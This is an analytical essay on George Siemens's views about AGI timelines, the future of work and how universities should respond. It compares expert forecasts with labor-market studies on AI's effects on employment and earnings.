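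In August he reported in SAIL that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, put the chance of AI eliminating humanity at 10 to 20 percent. "Whew. I thought it was higher," Siemens wrote. This is a joke and shouldn't be counted as an expert estimate. More seriously, he considered Hinton's hope that AI might care for people as a mother cares for a child inadequate.

Siemens wanted regulation and more involvement from universities. In the April issue, he said one of his main reasons for urging universities to build AI products was that important AI research had moved from university labs into companies. But a university that builds a tutor on OpenAI's model gets no say in how OpenAI trains the model. Building products may protect a university's independence in teaching, but it does little to reduce the danger he found terrifying.

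### How the forecasters compare

In SAIL's *Halted Innovation* in February 2025, Siemens quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. That is a much higher standard than doing most of the cognitive work people can do.

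In April, Siemens called the timeline in AI 2027 "provocative." AI 2027 is a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI outperforms the best human programmers in early 2027, then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The scenario describes one plausible path in detail, and several of its authors expected these developments to come later. Siemens did not take a side, but reported that some people thought the scenario ridiculous and that Bengio thought it worth reading.

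The authors' forecasts have since moved closer to the timeline in their own story. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the author with the shortest timeline had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

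A few days later Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65 percent. Legg uses that term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. The top of the AI Futures Project's range is also 65 percent, but for a system that beats top experts at nearly everything, which is far harder than matching an ordinary person. An author who gives that forecast is therefore much more bullish than Legg. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, also sets a high standard for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expected it within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029.

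The forecast closest to the condition Siemens posed comes from Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Automating AI Research*, he gave at least a 60 percent chance that AI research and development with no human involved would happen by the end of 2028. By this he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor, and he describes his conclusion as a reluctant one. Such a system could produce the exponential acceleration Siemens imagined, but it would not necessarily set its own goals, because it might build the successor on a company's instructions.

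Other forecasters expect AGI much later. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu thought it would take another three decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about a more demanding milestone, AI that could sustain itself and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. Much of their disagreement is about robots and practical know-how, and a university would not need to wait for either before rethinking its degrees.

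For a university, the difference between 2027 and 2029 is small. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 graduates in 2030, after the dates predicted by nearly all the short timelines. If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, the same student will be in their late forties when AGI arrives and will have had most of a career to use what they learned.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the date of AGI matters much less than this suggests. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate stages, each with its own limits on speed. A model may improve in months, but a hospital still has to test it, change its procedures and work out who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic transformation to take decades. They do not forecast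 a year for AGI, and have argued that no single threshold of capability would set off sudden economic effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to the decades that factory owners took to redesign their buildings for electricity, a history Siemens also uses. Siemens takes it as a reason to start redesigning universities now, while they take it as evidence that redesign is slow even when the technology works. These lessons are compatible, but the timescales conflict. Siemens wrote in SAIL's *Jobs. Beingness* (2025) that there was no "big window" in which to rethink higher education. If adoption is slow, employers will also take years to change what they want from graduates, and universities have longer than he thought.

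Slow adoption protects some parts of a university better than others. Students can use a new model on an essay the day it comes out, without waiting for their university to adopt it, so universities have to change how they assess students almost at once, whatever happens with AGI. The case for redesigning degrees depends much more on how quickly work changes.

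## Statements on jobs, obsolete knowledge and the limits of forecasting, 2023 to 2026

Siemens uses the idea of cognitive escalation, the move to more abstract work, to explain how work will change. In SAIL's *Students, Life Coach, Agents* (April 2025), he wrote that people cannot out-compute AI, so they will have to do higher-order tasks. Universities would then have to focus less on what students know and more on what kind of people they become. His examples were coding and business analysis, where AI could already do much of what students used to learn step by step. The idea dates from about two years earlier, when SAIL's *Beingness, USA AI Innovation Ecosystem, Psychology* advertised a webinar called "Cognitive Escalation" in March 2023.

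### Moving up a level

A programmer who builds claims software for an insurance company, for example, at first writes the code herself. Once an AI assistant can write reliable code, she decides how the claims database, the payment system and the website should fit together, and reviews the assistant's code. When AI agents can also propose a design, build it and test it, she tells them what the software has to achieve, decides which data they may access and checks the result. Her work becomes more abstract at each stage, but it still depends on what she learned earlier, because she can only catch a bad design if she knows how such systems fail.

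If agents also become good at checking results, the next level up is deciding what software the company should build, but someone already has that job, and the company may not need a second person to do it.

In May 2025 Siemens still expected people to arrive eventually at "sensemaking, wayfinding, and meaningmaking work", as he wrote in SAIL. He was less confident in his interview with Allison. "My concern is that this doesn't stop," he said, because AI keeps advancing towards each new layer of valuable work that people create. The interview is undated, but it took place after SNHU had absorbed Matter and Space and no later than April 2026. Late 2025 seems most likely, since Siemens mentioned a talk he gave "last year" on the art of being human, apparently his 2024 TEDx talk.

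By mid-2026 he sounded hopeful again. He told Sarlin on the Edtech Insiders podcast that once AI could do their work, people would do bigger, more complex and possibly more human things rather than sit and watch reality TV. But he worried about "large swaths of society", where he already saw AI having toxic effects on relationships.

Whether the hopeful or the worried version is right depends largely on how long each level of work remains human, which Siemens has not estimated. If people are still needed to direct agents for 20 years, a programmer can retrain once and finish her career, but if they are needed for only two, a student cannot complete a degree in it in time.

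Siemens told Allison that AI had affected entry-level programming jobs more than senior ones, and that senior engineers were "more critical than ever" because they structure the inputs to AI and check its outputs. He asked how universities could produce graduates who have those skills on the day they are hired. Fortune (2026) described the same difficulty in its coverage of a report by the consultancy PwC. Employers posted about 11 million early-career jobs in PwC's global data in 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018. In occupations highly exposed to AI, however, growth was increasingly in jobs that require judgment, which workers have usually developed later in their careers. Cognitive escalation describes people moving from one level to the next, but these graduates have to start above the first level.

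### What stays human

In June 2023, in SAIL's *What's left for humans?*, Siemens first listed what AI would leave to people: beingness, complex and networked problem solving, and consciousness. The abstract for a conference talk he was preparing at the time, *The Space for Humanity in the Age of AI* (2023), acknowledges that few areas of human thinking remained untouched by AI. In April 2025 he wrote that he had yet to see "a satisfying list" of the knowledge, skills and ways of being that people would need, so his own list presumably did not satisfy him either.

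AI progress has weakened the second item most. By late 2026 teams of AI agents were dividing up long tasks and passing results to one another, and AI had solved open problems in mathematics. Siemens told Sarlin that universities were trying to learn how to coordinate several agents. People still have a role in complex problems when the difficulty is getting others to agree. An AI may find the best site for a reservoir, but the people whose valley the reservoir would flood will want a say. That protects the role of residents and their representatives more than the jobs of the engineers who used to compare the sites.

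Consciousness is a strange thing to include, since Siemens admitted that he had not thought about it much, and only four months earlier he had argued that AI's value lies in what it moves people to do, whether or not it is aware. AI's success at tasks does not show whether it is conscious. But human consciousness will protect a job only if the customer cares about it. A dying patient may want to talk to someone who can feel grief, but few people care whether their tax adviser is conscious.

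Beingness has held up better, but AI is now part of the relationships through which character develops. In 2025 SAIL linked to a paper called "My Boyfriend is AI" and to a report of people turning to AI for confession and spiritual direction. Siemens treated both as causes for anxiety. Another issue of SAIL quoted a study in which people who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. This correlation does not show that chatbots made them lonely, because lonely people may use chatbots more. Either way, universities have a reason to take beingness seriously.

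In October 2025, Siemens raised the problem of how to charge for an education centred on human development, asking in SAIL what economic value it would have for learners. He partly answered the question when he told Sarlin that an applicant who tells Google he knows nothing about Python or neural networks, "but man, am I a delight to work with", probably won't get the job. Siemens concluded that wisdom and judgment need technical skills alongside them. That is sensible, but it means that beingness doesn't protect people from competition with AI, because AI keeps improving at the technical skills they would also need.

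### The effect on jobs

On 30 May 2025 Siemens wrote that AI would change work dramatically, with implications for society that were "significant and potentially catastrophic". He thought a future without work might give people time for the rest of life, but he found the prospect daunting and had little confidence that governments could make that future good. Many of the links in that issue were just as gloomy. One was to AI 2027, which by his summary predicted big job losses from late 2026. These were other people's forecasts, but he clearly gave his own view of a prediction that three billion humanoid robots could exist within 30 years, writing "this feels really low to me".

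He then noted that all this was happening while chatbots had had "roughly zero impact" on the economics of work. He was very probably linking to Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which had come out three weeks earlier. The two economists surveyed Danish workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024. Each time they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could plausibly affect, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered each survey. Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to June 2024.

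They used difference-in-differences, which here compares how pay changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT's release. If both groups' pay rose by 5 percent, the estimated effect of using chatbots is zero. They found roughly zero effect on both pay and hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving 2.8 percent of their working time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Controlled experiments had often found productivity gains above 15 percent, but mostly in the occupations where chatbots help most. Only 3 to 7 percent of the workers' productivity gains reached their pay.

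Because the study compares chatbot users with non-users, it would show no effect if AI lowered pay equally for every accountant in Denmark. The data also stop before capable agents were widely available. The study is therefore good evidence against large early effects from using chatbots, but much weaker evidence against Siemens's fear for the future.

In a revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard extended the records to December 2024 and again found no average effect, though they could now rule out only effects above 2 percent. But they did find changes in the work people did. About 17 percent of chatbot users in workplaces that actively promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or fitting AI tools into existing procedures, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and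 the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. This is some of the best evidence for cognitive escalation, but only for its first step, because the new tasks are not necessarily higher-level ones. For example, a clerk who used to write letters might now correct a chatbot's letters.

Later in 2025, Siemens wrote in SAIL about a new report on entry-level jobs. He called its numbers "alarming" because new graduates were losing out while existing employees continued to do well. He probably meant a study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) summarizes their findings. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 6 percent between late 2022 and mid-2025, while it rose among older workers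 in the same occupations. The 2025 paper's own data, however, showed that earnings had risen in the more exposed occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment.

Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but firms that encouraged chatbots didn't cause it, since they hired and kept young workers much as other firms did. This makes AI a less likely cause, but a firm that has not yet adopted AI might still stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon.

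More recent American figures show a larger problem. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that the new graduates most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. In *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), Irwin and Brown reported an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. It found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that employers had never hired these workers, rather than laying them off.

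The researchers said that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, rather than AI, might explain part of the gap between the number of jobs and its earlier trend. April 2023 was five months after ChatGPT's release, but it also followed a year of steep rises in interest rates. The researchers' evidence from job advertisements was somewhat better. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Even this could partly reflect unusually heavy junior hiring in those industries in 2021. A stronger test would be to repeat the Danish comparison with data from 2026 and check whether firms that use agents hire fewer graduates than similar firms that do not.

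The shortfall is about 4.5 percent of the expected white-collar jobs. That is serious, especially if it falls mostly on people in their twenties, but it is far from a future without work.

### Urgency without a date

Siemens told Allison that "we may be only a few years away" from much of what universities teach becoming obsolete. In the same interview he said that nobody could make intelligent predictions, and that anyone proved right in three years would be "simply lucky, not prescient".

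These statements can be reconciled, because a university can have reason to prepare for a change without knowing when it will come, just as people insure their houses without knowing when a fire will start. Suppose preparing for its courses to become obsolete would cost a university $10 million, and would save it $100 million if they became obsolete within five years. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 10 percent, whichever year it happens.

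But somebody still has to judge whether the chance is above 10 percent. If Siemens literally means that nobody can predict anything useful about AI, he has no grounds for saying the chance is 20 percent rather than 1 percent. He can still argue for urgency by making the weaker claim that nobody knows which skills will lose their value or in what year, but that software engineering has already changed fast enough to make the danger real.

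Uncertainty is a bigger problem for his remedy. Unlike a homeowner, who knows what a fire does, a university doesn't know which parts of its curriculum will fail, so a complete redesign might prepare students for the wrong future. Siemens's advice to Allison was much more cautious than his calls for systems change. He would keep analytical skills, history and exposure to different viewpoints, add technical skills, and have every graduate start a business and fail at it. He thought long-term planning "feels counterproductive" and recommended dealing with the next task, as a traveller in a new country gets off the plane, finds the luggage and then looks for the connecting flight, although the traveller already has a destination.

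He gave a better argument for acting early when he told Sarlin about a master's degree in learning analytics he had developed at the University of Texas at Arlington. Getting permission to teach it took five years and a document of about 500 pages. A university that takes that long to approve a degree cannot wait until employers lose interest in a subject before it starts developing a replacement. Speeding up approvals would help in almost any future, so the case for it does not depend on a forecast of AI.

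In *Human and artificial cognition* (2022), Siemens, Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues noted that predictions of human-level machines "range from years to decades to never". They set these predictions aside and thought education researchers should give priority to how AI was already affecting learning and decisions. According to an attendee's notes in *Aotearoa AI Tertiary Network (ATAIN)*, Siemens told an audience in New Zealand in February 2026 that it was almost impossible to anticipate what would happen, and that the data did not support claims that AI was replacing software developers.

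He was bolder with Sarlin a few months later, predicting that within six to twelve months people would probably be watching an agent do their current digital work. He then narrowed this to "growing segments" of that work. He expected knowledge work to follow software engineering, though not completely, because software has clear rules and a programmer can quickly see whether a program runs, while the flaws in a strategy memo can go unnoticed for a year.

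Siemens's twelve-month prediction runs until mid-2027, but "growing segments" is so vague that the prediction could hardly fail. In New Zealand he had already shown Claude, Anthropic's AI model, turning a folder of documents into a slide presentation while he managed and approved the work. A harder test would be whether agents can handle most of SNHU's transfer-credit decisions with few corrections from staff.

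Siemens described senior software engineers as in greater demand and juniors as under pressure, with no clear evidence of mass replacement. If other knowledge work follows the same path, his account suggests something milder than catastrophe, at least at first. His darker warning would come true only if agents also did the senior engineers' work, which is what he fears when he says that escalation doesn't stop.

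### Denial, drudgery and the anti-AI movement

Siemens told Allison that almost no one was seriously asking how to design learning when nobody knows which knowledge will last. He explained this with *The Denial of Death*, in which Ernest Becker argued that people build elaborate ways to avoid looking at realities that overwhelm them. Siemens thought the future of knowledge had become one of those realities. He said people respond to it with "existential freeze" and then go on with their lives.

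The comparison may describe some university leaders well, but it assumes that the obsolescence of most degrees is as certain as death, which Siemens needs to show. From outside, a leader who has studied AI and expects slow change looks much like one who cannot bear to think about it. Siemens offered Sarlin a kinder explanation, that universities are often slow on purpose because a big change can affect students for the rest of their lives. He also described a meeting in Boston where AI leaders from many universities had compared their plans, so the phrase "almost no one" was too strong by mid-2026.

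Siemens hopes AI will free people from drudgery. He compared it to the machines that replaced oxen in the fields and spared much of humanity from physical toil. He thought many academic critics missed the appeal because their work involves little tedium. He conceded that the vision might seem naive and said it would come about only if people designed for it.

So far workers seem to have put much of the time they save back into work. In the Danish study, 85 percent of chatbot users reported using saved time for other job tasks. Farm machinery freed people from ploughing but did not guarantee them a living. Whether AI gives people leisure or unemployment depends on who receives the income from the work it does. In May 2025 Siemens had little confidence in governments, which is hard to reconcile with his hope because governments would have to do much of the designing.

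He also told Allison that the anti-AI movement was on track to become one of the most powerful social movements of our lifetimes, though he had just attributed successful forecasts to luck. AI makes a "brilliant scapegoat", he said, because it affects so many parts of life and seems to have a will of its own. People can blame it for a lost job, bad customer service or rising costs, and groups that otherwise disagree can unite against it. He thought the AI companies had made this worse by talking so much about the harm their products would do.

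Siemens wondered how much criticism of AI came from people protecting their own influence, but he shares several of the critics' complaints. He told Sarlin that universities should examine AI's environmental effects, data centre construction in poorer areas and the "uncomfortable plagiarism aspect" of how companies trained their models. He also believes that AI may do catastrophic damage to work, which is a good reason for people to oppose it. The employment figures of 2026 are not yet enough to tell how many of the graduates who blame AI for a lost job were replaced by an agent, and how many are making AI a scapegoat for the effects of high interest rates.
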